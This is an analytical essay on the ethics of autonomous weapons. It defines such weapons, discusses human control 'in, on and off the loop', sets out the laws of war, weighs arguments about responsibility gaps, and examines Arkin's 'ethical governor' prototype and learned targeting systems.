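# Military AI: does the moral difficulty lie in the machines or in the people who use them?

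## What autonomous weapons are and what acting ethically in war means

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Armed forces have fielded a few for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles or destroy radars, and better machine vision now makes it plausible to use them against vehicles and people. Philosophers, lawyers, engineers and officers disagree about whether that would be wrong, and if so why. Some argue that the moral difficulty lies in people, who choose the wars and the targets and cannot agree on what is right, and that a machine could in principle behave as well as a soldier. Opponents reply that a machine cannot meet the moral requirements for killing, or that nobody is responsible when a machine kills the wrong person. Governments have not settled the matter. In November 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress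 on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), states meeting in Geneva gave themselves two years to work out an international instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition depends mostly on the word "selects". In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the American forces, selection means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, explains the mechanism in *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*. Sensors take in the surroundings, software compares the readings with a "target profile" (a general description of the kind of thing to attack), and a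 match triggers the strike. The person who launched the weapon therefore does not choose the particular target, and may not know what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

An autonomous weapon doesn't need much intelligence. It can follow a rule as crude as "dive at any source of this radar signal". The British Ministry of Defence used a much more demanding definition in 2018, when it reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent" and decide on a course of action without human oversight. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to a British parliamentary committee in March 2023, the international relations professor Christian Enemark objected that this definition seems to cover only highly sophisticated systems that do not yet exist. The definition also allowed the ministry to say that it had no plans to develop lethal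 autonomous weapons. Enemark urged the government to move towards the American and Red Cross definitions, under which some existing weapons count as autonomous.

Three kinds of military technology are easy to confuse with autonomous weapons. One is the remotely piloted drone, which may take off, navigate and land by itself, but an operator on the ground chooses the target and fires.

A guided missile steers itself towards something a person has already chosen. One example is the American AMRAAM air-to-air missile, which the political scientist Michael Horowitz discusses in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016). The pilot usually cannot see the enemy aircraft and decides to launch from long-range radar data. The missile then uses its own navigation and radar to find and destroy the aircraft. The American directive calls such missiles semi-autonomous, provided that procedures make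 it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the area the missile searches when its seeker switches on. A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if the operator chooses a group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not if the operator chooses only a model of tank and leaves the weapon to find examples of it.

In practice, it can be unclear whether a person or a weapon selected a target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 essay by Noah Tan, describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one, the Pentagon's directive does not settle whether a person or the drones selected those targets.

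A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a human to approve, but does not fire weapons itself. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced new AI tools of this kind for targeting and battle management. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported the Pentagon's assurance that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". The value of a commander's approval depends on how thoroughly the system's proposals are checked first.

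### In, on and off the loop

Military writers describe the human role in terms of a "loop", the sequence of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a person *in* the loop, the weapon cannot attack until somebody approves the target. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, reportedly works this way. Its software can find and track a potential target, but the operator makes the final decision to attack or abort, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive that Just Security cites.

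With a person *on* the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires by itself while someone supervises and can stop it. Ships carry close-in defence guns, such as the American Phalanx, against incoming missiles and aircraft. Normally an operator identifies the threat and fires. When too many threats arrive at once, the operator can switch to an automatic mode, in which the computer does both unless someone stops it with an override switch.

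A weapon *off* the loop (many writers say "out of" the loop) needs no supervision after launch. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, flies over a large area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then crashes into the source and explodes. It needs no communication link to an operator, but its makers limited its flight to a set time and area.

Some weapons are hard to place in these categories. *Warfare* (2026), a short encyclopedia entry, classifies the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence as off the loop because no human can monitor and react at anything like the machine's speed. That seems right about human control, if not about how the systems are built, since an override switch gives very little control when nobody has time to press it. The Altius can reportedly run a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but its users keep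 a person in the loop. The same drone could become an autonomous weapon if its users' orders changed.

### What is in use, and how sure anyone is

There is no real doubt that militaries already use defensive guns that can fire automatically. In 2016, Horowitz counted more than two dozen militaries with close-in weapon systems, many of which had an automatic mode. Countries had by then used these systems for decades without opposition. The Harpy has existed since the early 1990s.

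Reports of newer offensive weapons are much less reliable. Ukrainian intelligence says that in February 2025 Russia deployed an autonomous loitering munition, the V2U, that can find, select and attack targets with no operator involved. Ukraine is well placed to examine the wreckage, but it is also a party to the war. A 2021 United Nations report described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya attacking supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that it was fully autonomous, which the manufacturer, STM, disputes. A missing data link would not prove full autonomy, because an operator may have chosen the target before the link was lost. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could carry on after losing the signal.

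Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons. A Pentagon official went further in June 2026 and said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official must have been leaving out the Phalanx, which does both in its automatic mode. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters in November 2026, mentions concern about weapons with autonomous capabilities in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, but adds that the degree of autonomy varies. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a person or a program chose a target, because the damage looks the same and armies do not publish the software settings and orders that would settle the question.

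### The rules that bind an attack

International humanitarian law, which governs how wars may be fought, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to rifles. Three of its rules matter most here, and one example illustrates them all. Suppose an army has mounted an air-defence radar on the roof of a village school. Its enemy wants to destroy the radar and has a munition like the Harpy.

*Distinction* is the duty to aim attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. The radar is a military object even on a roof, and the children and teachers below it are still civilians. So the attacker may aim at the radar but not at them.

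*Proportionality* forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. If the target is a radar next to a school, a strike at two in the morning will probably destroy an empty building. At ten on a school day it may kill a hundred children, and it is hard to think of a radar important enough to justify that. Between these extremes, the answer depends on what the radar does. One that guides missiles against an imminent rescue flight matters more than one that covers an empty valley. The rule gives no formula for weighing lives against radars, so conscientious officers can disagree. Proportionality also depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect at the time, so a strike can be lawful even if it turns out terribly, or unlawful even if it hurts nobody.

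*Precautions in attack* are the steps an attacker must take to get the other two right. Planners must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must choose weapons and timing that keep civilian harm low, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the strike if it becomes clear that the harm would be excessive. In the village this means finding out that the building is a school, waiting for night, perhaps using a smaller warhead, and calling off the strike if a family turns out to be sheltering inside.

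The Harpy is passable at distinction in a narrow sense, because enemy radar signals usually come from enemy radars, but nothing in its target profile represents a child. Horowitz points out that it will destroy a radar on a school as readily as one on a military base, so the person who launches it has to make sure beforehand that the target is lawful. Enemark adds that it apparently cannot reliably break off an attack when people unexpectedly come close. Its users must therefore make all the proportionality judgments and take most of the precautions before launch, based on a forecast of who will be near any radar in the area during the flight.

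### Three meanings of "as ethical as a human"

Suppose engineers build a better munition that carries a camera, recognises schools, and waits to strike until nobody is near the radar. Over many missions, it spares civilians as reliably as a good pilot would. Is it as ethical as the pilot?

If the question is about conduct, yes. The same radars go and the same children live.

It is much less clear whether an autonomous weapon can act ethically if that means acting for the right reasons. A pilot might wait because there are children in the building, while a munition waits because its software has counted more human shapes below a certain height than a limit somebody set. Enemark discusses machine vision that learns not to target small people, and argues that physical features are only stand-ins for what matters morally. He thinks judging a situation means asking who is there and why, in the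 light of experience, and that sensing shapes does not amount to this. One might reply that the reason for waiting hardly matters to the children who are spared. Part of Enemark's worry can be restated as a worry about conduct, because children asleep under blankets do not present small upright shapes, and if the stand-in fails often enough the munition will kill people a pilot would have spared. But the claim about reasons also implies that something is missing even if the munition never makes a mistake.

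The remaining meaning is being answerable for what one does. Suppose the pilot and the munition each strike in error at noon, when the school is full. Investigators can ask the pilot what she saw and why she fired. A court can convict her, and she can feel remorse. Investigators can recover a log from the munition and scrap the weapon, but scrapping it is not punishment, and blaming it would be confused. People also dispute whether someone else can fairly answer for what it did, or whether there is a responsibility gap (a wrongful harm done by a machine for which no one can fairly be held responsible).

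So a machine could match a human in conduct and still fail on both reasons and answerability. Conversely, a soldier who murders prisoners, as soldiers have done throughout history, can be fully answerable for terrible conduct.

Judging a machine's conduct requires a standard. Enemark objects that supporters of autonomous weapons compare machines with soldiers' past failures and not with what soldiers might become, so if soldiers behaved worse in future, worse machines would meet the standard. The standard also has to account for mercy. The law may permit a soldier to shoot an enemy who seems about to surrender but has not yet done so, and some soldiers hold their fire. A machine that applied the law perfectly would shoot. Whether it behaved as well as the soldier who held fire depends on whether behaving well means more than obeying the law.

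Much of the disagreement over autonomous weapons arises because people use "ethical" in different senses without saying which one they mean. Enemark told Parliament that "different understandings of what it means to be ethical" drive the debate. He separates outcome-focused arguments, which concern whether machines would lead to fewer unjust harms, from agency-focused ones, which concern whether a machine can make a moral decision at all. This distinction roughly follows an old one in moral philosophy.

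Consequentialists judge acts by their results, so they object to autonomous weapons only if the weapons make things worse, for instance by misidentifying civilians. They may object even to weapons that harm fewer civilians per strike, if fighting at machine speed makes wars escalate faster than anyone can follow.

Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong whatever their results, because they break a duty or deny people the respect they are owed. On this view, a machine that kills a lawful target without error may still wrong that person, because no moral agent decided that he should die. A moral agent is a being that can act on moral reasons and answer for what it does.

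Showing that machines kill fewer civilians therefore does not answer a deontologist who objects that machines lack moral reasons, and that objection gives a consequentialist no reason to prefer soldiers. The village school example shows how the blame can differ. The munition might misread a full classroom as empty. It might work as intended for a commander who ordered the attack during school hours and considered the children's deaths acceptable. Or it might destroy the radar at night and kill only the soldier tending it, without any person having chosen him as a target. If something is morally wrong with such a weapon, the fault could lie in what it does, in what people tell it to do, or in handing the decision over to it.

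## The view that the moral difficulty is human

One answer to the question of where the fault lies is that it always lies with people. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever its makers and users have set it to attack. If it kills the wrong person, somebody gave it a bad rule, or built, tested or used it badly. If people cannot agree on who the wrong person is, better engineering will not help them. In steps, the argument runs:

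1. An autonomous weapon applies targeting standards that people chose.
2. Where people agree on the standard, failing to meet it is a fault of design, testing or use.
3. Where they disagree, nothing the machine does could satisfy everyone.
4. So the moral difficulty that remains is human.

This argument is a reconstruction. Several authors defend one or two of its four steps, and some reach a similar conclusion, but none seems to have combined all four. Those who come closest argue from the nature of machines and the duties of commanders. They say little about moral disagreement, meaning disagreement about what is right that remains when people agree on the facts.

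### Whether the weapon decides anything

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that an autonomous weapon doesn't decide whom to kill. It executes targeting rules that people programmed into it before they switched it on. A common complaint is that a machine should not decide who dies, but in his view people who say this are treating the weapon as a kind of person. In his simplified example, the weapon aims and fires if the camera image matches an image in its database with a probability above 95%, and otherwise keeps searching. People chose both the images and the 95% threshold. So when the weapon kills, the person who decided to kill is whoever chose which kinds of people and objects it would attack.

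Heller accepts that this differs from firing a rifle at a particular person. The Red Cross thinks the difference matters morally. It argues that the attacker's intention should be directly linked to the result, and that someone who has chosen only a type of target has not formed an intention about each attack.

Heller answers that armed forces have fought this way for decades. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range when a helicopter drops it on a sonar contact. The CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine of the Cold War, distinguished enemy submarines from friendly ones by their sound and fired at any Soviet submarine that came close enough. Artillery crews fire barrages across an area without aiming at anyone in particular. Hardly anybody called these methods unethical on the grounds that the attacker did not know the exact target.

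This argument works against anyone who accepts the torpedo and rejects the autonomous weapon for that reason alone, but it does not show that the torpedo is acceptable. The torpedo is also an easy case, because submarines rarely carry civilians. People also set the rule "attack any armoured vehicle", but in a crowded town they can foresee far less of what will follow.

The claim that people chose the standard is harder to defend for weapons that learn. People supply examples and set a threshold, and training produces the method for telling one thing from another. Nobody writes that method down, and perhaps nobody could. Suppose that every enemy lorry in the training photographs happened to have a canvas cover. The weapon may then attack covered lorries, including one that carries a family's furniture, even though its makers chose enemy lorries as the target. Heller relies here on the legal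 scholar Tim McFarland, who grants that developers may not foresee what such a machine does but says that it still operates in accordance with its programming. That is true, but developers can cause a machine to follow a rule without having chosen that rule.

A weaker version of the claim is still defensible. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018), a paper on modelling machine ethics on human virtues, accepts that people can argue about the correct moral standards for machines but holds that humans must ultimately define them. This is a claim about who has the authority to set the standard, so it can be correct even when a weapon has learned the wrong one. The weapon that attacks covered lorries is then defective, and the question is who is at fault. The paper also finds no theoretical reason why groups of interacting machines could not develop moral-like patterns of behaviour of their own, though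 it sets that possibility aside. It would be rash to set it aside for a swarm of weapons that adapt to one another.

### Robillard's dilemma

Michael Robillard, a military ethicist and Iraq war veteran, reaches a conclusion like Heller's for different reasons. He mainly argues against the idea of a responsibility gap, which the philosopher Robert Sparrow made prominent. Robillard (2017) objects in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* that the idea requires a weapon that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. He thinks such a weapon is impossible, because a weapon either is a moral agent or isn't.

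If an autonomous weapon is a moral agent, it is responsible for its targeting decisions, just as a soldier would be. But it would also have rights, or at least interests that people ought to take into account. Robillard argues in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* that turning the weapon off, reprogramming it or making it fight our wars could then seriously wrong it.

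If the weapon is not a moral agent, responsibility falls on the people who designed, authorised and used it. Each is responsible to the extent that they knew, or should have known, what harm they were contributing to, and could have acted otherwise. If no reasonable person could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident and nobody is to blame, as when any other weapon malfunctions unforeseeably. Robillard does not regard this as a troubling gap. Since a weapon must either be an agent or not, he concludes that responsibility gaps do not exist.

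In *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, Robillard (2025) is fairly sure that no program will ever be conscious, and says that appeals to "emergence" or "deep neural nets" explain consciousness no better than magic does. The dilemma doesn't depend on this prediction. If he is right, there are "no killer robots, just us", and if he is wrong, the machine itself is responsible.

In *The 'Killer Robots' Are Us* (2018), an opinion piece for The New York Times, Robillard uses "us" to mean an institution. He asks readers to imagine a group of people who carry out by hand exactly the procedure that a robot's software carries out. One could fill in the details like this. A clerk compares each photograph from the front with an album of enemy vehicles. A second clerk counts the matching features, a third checks whether the count is high enough, and if it is, the last clerk presses a button that fires a missile.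 None of the clerks picks a target. If the missile hits a bus, investigators will ask who wrote the procedure, who approved it and who knew that it made mistakes. They may find it hard to divide the blame, but Robillard points out that this is a problem with any collective action, including those behind the Challenger disaster and the BP oil spill. He sees no moral difference between running the procedure on a computer and running it in an office building full of workers.

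The comparison seems right about blame, but it is less clear that it makes the weapon acceptable. Robillard asks whether an army organised like this would be any less problematic than the robot, and a critic can answer that both are terrible. Real clerks can look up from the album, notice that the convoy is a wedding party, and refuse to go on. The thought experiment rules this out by requiring them to do only what the software does, which gives the critic a reason to object to the army as well as the robot.

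A reader who commented on Robillard's blog post raised a more practical worry. If a weapon learns what to attack and then fires without anyone's approval, many people will each have contributed a little to the result, and it may be impossible to work out who should answer for what. A responsibility gap could then exist in practice even if none exists in principle. Robillard partly answers this in his 2025 essay. He says that assigning responsibility in such cases is complicated and imprecise but not impossible, and he suggests borrowing strict liability from the law on defective drugs. But strict liability makes people pay for harm whether or not they were at fault, so it might compensate a dead man's family without identifying anyone who did wrong.

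As weapons learn more, people can foresee fewer of the mistakes the weapons will make, so more of those mistakes also count as "accidents". Robillard could reply that it is reckless to launch a weapon that one knows will make unforeseeable mistakes. That seems correct, and it means we should examine the decision to launch.

### When people agree on the standard

Lukas Filler comes closest to stating the argument's conclusion in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter from the Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, an American defence institute. He holds that the lasting ethical challenge is how humans choose to use machines, not how machines behave. If AI leaves nobody accountable for a death, Filler blames an institution that chose this or let it happen through negligence.

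In one of his examples, an algorithm learns from urban data to flag certain behaviour as hostile. An army then uses it in the countryside, where the same behaviour is ordinary civilian life. The algorithm works as designed, and the fault lies with the person who trusted its certification without thinking about where they were using it.

Filler compares commanders who use AI with the captain of a warship. Under U.S. Navy regulations, a captain is responsible for a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin, because it was her job to build a crew that could sail safely without her. Similarly, a commander can delegate the execution of an attack to software and remain responsible for it. Filler worries that commanders will use the software as a "moral car wash", with so many calculations, confidence scores and approvals between them and the killing that it feels technically authorised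 and nobody feels that they chose it. He likens this to Hannah Arendt's account of bureaucracies that diluted responsibility through administrative procedure, which is roughly the danger in Robillard's office. Detailed logs help investigators reconstruct what happened, but they don't remove this danger, and a person still has to answer for the killing.

Filler therefore requires commanders to be able to explain when and why a system is reliable before they launch it. If they can't, they have not earned the authority to delegate killing to it. If nobody can reliably understand a system in the setting where it will operate, using it is unethical and unlawful, however capable it is. This standard covers most cases like the covered lorries. The commander was at fault if she launched the weapon without finding out how it behaved, even though she did not choose the rule it had learned.

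Heller wants something similar, which the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". Before the fighting starts, people choose a lawful class of targets and check that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers. Unlike a soldier under fire, they can do this calmly and with time to consult others.

So where people agree on the standard, most failures to meet it are plausibly somebody's fault. The exceptions are failures caused by flaws that no reasonable test would have revealed. Calling such a flaw a "fault of testing" only means that the tests did not find it.

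A bigger objection is that people can agree completely on how a weapon should behave and still disagree about whether to have it. Consequentialists and deontologists can divide this way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that some consequentialists find it ethically problematic to restrict weapons that would kill fewer innocent people, and that even opponents have to consider whether it is ethical for one side to hold back alone. The disagreement extends to the engineers. In an exchange on the design of such weapons, John Forge maintains that a moral person must not engage in weapons research at all, while Jai Galliott warns that such a sweeping position would have unintended consequences.

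Heller himself thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they could make it easier for democratic governments to go to war. Voters dislike wars in which their own soldiers die, and research suggests that they also dislike wars that kill many foreign civilians, so machines that reduced both kinds of death would weaken public opposition to war. A weapon that never broke a rule would make this problem worse. Heller adds that the same objection applies to most weapons of the past century, so he treats it as an objection to modern warfare generally. Filler, by contrast, argues that a commander who refuses a more discriminating AI system and uses a cruder human process accepts civilian deaths she could have avoided.

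Because these disputes are between people, a defender of the argument can treat them as further cases of human disagreement, even though they are not about faults of design, testing or use. "The standard" must then cover whether to use the weapon at all, as well as what it may attack.

### When people disagree

No machine can satisfy people who want opposite things. Heller discusses a real example from the philosopher Michael Walzer. At Anzio in the Second World War, some British soldiers saw a German soldier enjoying the spring weather, unaware that he was exposed to their fire. They could lawfully have shot him, but they decided to scare him away. Their sergeant said they should have killed him, since he would now tell his friends where the trenches were. Walzer treats the soldiers' choice as an example of compassion. A robot in their place could not have satisfied both Walzer and the sergeant.

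Some disagreements leave a machine with an option that nobody thinks is wrong. If one officer thinks a strike is permissible and another thinks it is forbidden, neither can object if the machine holds its fire. Every option is wrong according to someone only if somebody thinks the strike is *required*. That belief is common in war, because an enemy you spare may later kill your own soldiers.

Failing to satisfy everyone is also different from acting wrongly. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) shows how the two might be connected. Moral anti-realists, as the paper describes them, think that morality is a product of human minds. If they are right, a machine can only repeat the inconsistent judgments it learned from people. A moral quandary would have no right answer, so some people would always judge the machine's answer wrong. Moral realists think that some answers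 are correct whatever anyone believes. If they are right, a machine could act rightly at Anzio even though it couldn't satisfy everyone, and whoever objected would be mistaken.

The argument also helps supporters of autonomous weapons less than it might seem to. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who work on giving machines ethical principles, write in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) that it is unfair to reject their whole field because people disagree about some extreme dilemmas. But they also say that people should not let machines act autonomously in areas where there is no consensus on the right behaviour. One can agree with them that the difficulty is human and still want to keep the machines out until people resolve it. Applied to war, their rule would probably permit guns that shoot down missiles over open sea, but it would exclude most attacks in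 towns, where people disagree about how many civilian deaths are proportionate.

Heller would reply that keeping machines out of the decision doesn't help much. A proportionality judgment may require someone to compare vital civilian infrastructure with a single tank and its four soldiers, and he notes that many military lawyers doubt whether human soldiers can apply the test. On this view, a ban on machines would leave the decision to whichever officer was on duty, without resolving the disagreement over how to make such comparisons. That might still be better, because different officers will judge differently and can change their minds, whereas an army that copies one disputed answer into ten thousand weapons repeats any mistake in all of them.

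### Two thought experiments

In a hypothetical case, two colonels share command of a munition that never gets a fact wrong. It predicts exactly how many civilians a strike will kill and what military gain the strike will bring. It also has a setting for how many civilian deaths to accept for a given gain. The target is a bridge, and destroying it will delay an enemy column by a day and kill three people who live underneath. The colonels agree on all the facts, but one thinks three deaths are too many for a day's delay, while the other, whose brigade is retreating from the column, thinks the delay is clearly worth it.

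In this case the difficulty lies with the people, because the two colonels disagree about how many deaths to allow. The munition will hold its fire if they set the limit at two and strike if they set it at three. Either way, one of them will believe the result was wrong, and a better sensor would not change that. Replacing the munition with an excellent pilot would not help either, because the colonels would then argue about what to order her to do. She might refuse the order, but that would only add a third opinion.

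A major might object that no machine should kill anyone, whatever its settings. Sending the pilot would remove her objection but leave the colonels' quarrel unchanged. Her dispute with her colleagues is about the machine, even though it is also between humans.

*Unanimous commanders and an unreliable machine.* This time the commanders all agree that nobody should strike the bridge while anyone is underneath. The munition scans for people and aborts the attack if it detects any, but it misses them one time in fifty. One night it misses a family and kills them. There is no moral disagreement, since everyone involved, including the officers who launched the weapon, thinks the family should have lived. The munition has to get better at detecting people in the dark, and agreement among the commanders does not improve its detection.

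Who is responsible is a separate question. Filler would hold the commanders responsible if they knew about the error rate and took the risk, or if they were negligent in never asking about it. If careful testing had found no errors and the munition failed only in freak weather, Robillard could call the failure an accident. So even if people are always responsible for what goes wrong, a machine's shortcomings can still be the problem they need to solve.

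The commanders agree that nobody under the bridge should die, but they may also disagree about how large a chance of killing someone is acceptable. One might launch if the munition missed one time in fifty, another only if it missed one time in ten thousand, and a third might refuse at any error rate. Engineers can reduce the error rate, but their expertise can't determine when it is low enough. The problem is purely technical only if the commanders also agree on the acceptable risk, in which case they would not use the munition until it met their figure.

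### Handing over the decision

Suppose finally that the commanders agree on everything and the machine never makes a mistake. If human disagreement and human error were the only sources of moral difficulty, this case would involve none.

Some philosophers think a serious moral difficulty does lie in the machines. Heller quotes Alex Leveringhaus, who says one could imagine a "technologically perfect" killer robot that complied fully with the moral rules for fighting and still oppose it. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue that even a weapon that followed the principles of just war at least as well as soldiers do would lack the moral agency needed to use lethal force. They acknowledge that critics have had trouble explaining why it should matter so much whether a person or a machine does the killing, and they ask whether the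 worry differs from worries about human-guided long-range weapons.

Heller doubts that it does. The people killed by a bomber at 25,000 feet are as faceless to its crew as an autonomous weapon's victims are to the commander who activated it. As with the torpedo, a critic can respond by condemning both. Heller concedes that someone who thinks killing by machine is wrong whatever the consequences can't be rebutted, because that view rests on premises one either accepts or doesn't. This is a large concession for the argument from human disagreement, which requires that no moral difficulty remains once people agree and the machine works.

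Filler places responsibility with humans throughout, but two parts of his position are hard to reconcile. He says that humans must keep the authority to kill, for the sake of dignity as well as accountability, and that nobody can fully encode proportionality. He also allows a commander to authorise a system to attack certain kinds of target within set limits, which he calls delegating execution. These views are consistent only if the commander has judged proportionality in advance for every attack the weapon might make, which she can do for an empty stretch of sea but hardly for a town.

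A defender of the argument could say that people hand the decision over, so if doing so is wrong, the wrong is still human. That is true, but it makes the conclusion nearly trivial, because people are behind every landmine and gas attack too. The more interesting claim is that nothing is wrong once a weapon reliably does what everyone agrees it should. Consequentialists can accept that claim, but the major on the bridge cannot, because her objection would disappear if a pilot dropped the same bomb on the same people.

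## The view that machines can act as ethically as soldiers

The major on the bridge would rather send a pilot than a machine. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks people like her expect too much of pilots. Armies have slaughtered civilians for millennia, and he doubts that anyone will reform them. He is more hopeful about robots because the standard they have to meet is low. As the philosopher Don Howard restates the argument in Dakota Digital Review's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, an autonomous weapon only has to be morally better than the average soldier, not perfect. Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is an American army survey from the Iraq War, in which troops admitted to war crimes and showed how little they knew about the law.

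A robot feels no fear, hunger or fatigue, and it won't burn down a village because a friend died there. It also has no life of its own to protect. When a car approaches a checkpoint without slowing down, a soldier who waits risks being killed by a bomber, so she may be justified in shooting a man whose brakes have failed. A robot in her place can wait until it is sure, because waiting too long would risk the robot rather than a soldier's life.

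A robot's ability to wait without risking a soldier's life is a good reason to keep soldiers away from checkpoints. It is not yet a reason to let the robot decide whether to fire, because a remote operator in a bunker could wait just as safely. The argument is also weaker if twenty soldiers are sleeping behind the checkpoint, because waiting then puts their lives at risk. And holding fire when unsure is a design choice; Howard notes that another army could make firing the default.

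Some versions of the claim are much stronger. According to Paul Scharre's summary of Arkin, autonomous weapons "could be programmed to never break the laws of war". The summary is quoted in *War criminality* (2022) by Article 36, a campaign group that itself wants to prohibit weapons that target people directly. In *The Future of War*, Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019) conclude that ethically programmed weapons should do all the fighting in place of human soldiers once the technology is good enough. By "ethical" they mean that the weapon follows the laws of war and its rules of engagement (the orders that say when a force may fire). They set aside whether anyone can build such a weapon, so their conclusion applies only if someone does.

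### The ethical governor

Arkin did try to build part of one. The U.S. Army Research Office gave him $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM, and in 2009 he and his colleagues described a prototype they called an ethical governor. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running within safe limits. Arkin's version is software that sits between the robot's controller, which proposes actions, and the weapons.

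The basic idea is easy to write down. Let ρ be the lethal response that the controller proposes. Let E be the set of lethal responses that are ethically permissible in the situation, and U the set of those that are not. The governor g then works as follows:

g(ρ) = ρ if ρ is in E

g(ρ) = ∅ if ρ is in U

Here ∅ is the "null response", in which the robot doesn't fire and continues its mission. The difficult part is sorting responses into E and U, which the governor does in four steps.

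1. **Identify the target.** The robot's perception software labels what it detects, for instance as a combatant or a noncombatant, and attaches a measure of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot may not attack, though it may move to get a better look.
2. **Check what is forbidden.** Some prohibitions come from the laws of war and stay in permanent memory, which nobody can change without a special two-key permission. Others come from the rules of engagement for the mission. Each is a logical condition, such as "the target is identified AND the target is near a cultural landmark". If any of these conditions is true, the governor substitutes the null response.
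3. **Check what is required.** At least one order must oblige the robot to attack. Otherwise it holds its fire, even if nothing forbids the attack.
4. **Limit the harm.** The governor starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. It rejects any point that would break a prohibition. If the remaining harm is still too great, it tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon will do, it substitutes the null response.

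The third step is stricter than the law, which permits many attacks without requiring them. Under this step, the robot never kills on its own initiative, and it never spares an enemy it has been ordered to attack unless a prohibition protects him, such as the ban on attacking someone who has surrendered.

In the fourth step, whether the expected civilian harm is "too great" depends on a table. People grade the importance of the target from 1 to 5 and the expected harm as none, low, medium or high. A target of grade 1 justifies no civilian harm, grade 2 justifies low harm, grades 3 and 4 medium harm, and grade 5 high harm. The designers said that these values were hypothetical. An army would have to choose real values, which the two colonels at the bridge could not agree on.

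### A convoy near a hospital

Arkin's team tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft with four Hellfire missiles and two guided bombs finds an enemy convoy of grade 2. A hospital is west of the convoy, a crowded apartment building is north of it, and a parked taxi is south of it.

The controller proposes an attack. The software has identified the convoy with enough certainty, no prohibition covers the convoy itself, and the mission orders oblige the aircraft to engage enemy convoys. The governor then looks for a way to carry out the attack. It tries a bomb first because the simulation's invented weapons data rate a bomb 90% effective against a small convoy and a Hellfire only 20%. From some release points the blast would hit the hospital, which the laws of war forbid. From others it would damage the apartment building, which is too much harm for a target of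 this grade. Eventually the governor finds a point that spares both buildings and permits the attack, although the people in the taxi may die.

A computer can compare more release points than a pilot in a hurry, and this could save lives. But the scenario leaves out the hardest parts of the job. Arkin's team acknowledged making a "major assumption" that robots will be able to identify targets accurately amid the confusion of war. The team also had to decide that a possible death in a taxi counts as low harm, and that low harm is acceptable for a convoy near the bottom of the scale. An officer who disagreed would think that the governor had killed someone it should have spared, even though it had worked as designed.

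People can also overrule the governor. An operator can stop any attack with what Arkin compares to a big red button. If the operator insists on an attack that the governor has blocked, a program called the responsibility adviser explains why the robot will not fire, two people have to sign off, and military lawyers receive a message so that they can review the attack afterwards. Arkin hopes this will discourage unlawful attacks, and it may well do so. But a robot with this override can still break the laws of war, since two people who are willing to break them can make it fire.

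Howard thinks that a drone of this design would not, on its own, have fired on the Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which American forces attacked in October 2015. The hospital's coordinates would have been on a list of forbidden targets. This is plausible if somebody had loaded the right coordinates and two people hadn't insisted that the drone fire.

There is no sign that the American military adopted the governor. Arkin said that researchers hand in such projects and "get little or no feedback".

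### After hand-written rules

An obvious objection to the governor is that nobody can write a rule for every situation in war. Howard accepts this and calls some of Arkin's architecture dated. Since 2009, engineers have increasingly trained neural networks (software that learns patterns from examples) instead of writing out every rule. The imagined weapon that learned to attack covered lorries was trained this way.

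This kind of training could supply the target recognition that Arkin's team assumed, and engineers could keep hand-written prohibitions on top of it. But the prohibitions only work if the network labels targets correctly, and a rule against attacking ambulances won't protect one that the network has labelled as an army lorry. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) points out that such systems also need frequent updates, which makes them harder to test because the version that passed may no longer be the one in use.

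Howard wants to train the moral responses as well. His approach comes from virtue ethics, which emphasizes good character and habits more than rules. He and a colleague propose supplementing Arkin's rules with machines that acquire habits of moral response from experience, roughly as children do. This offers an answer to the objection that rules can't cover every situation, because a machine with good habits might cope with a case that no programmer had thought of.

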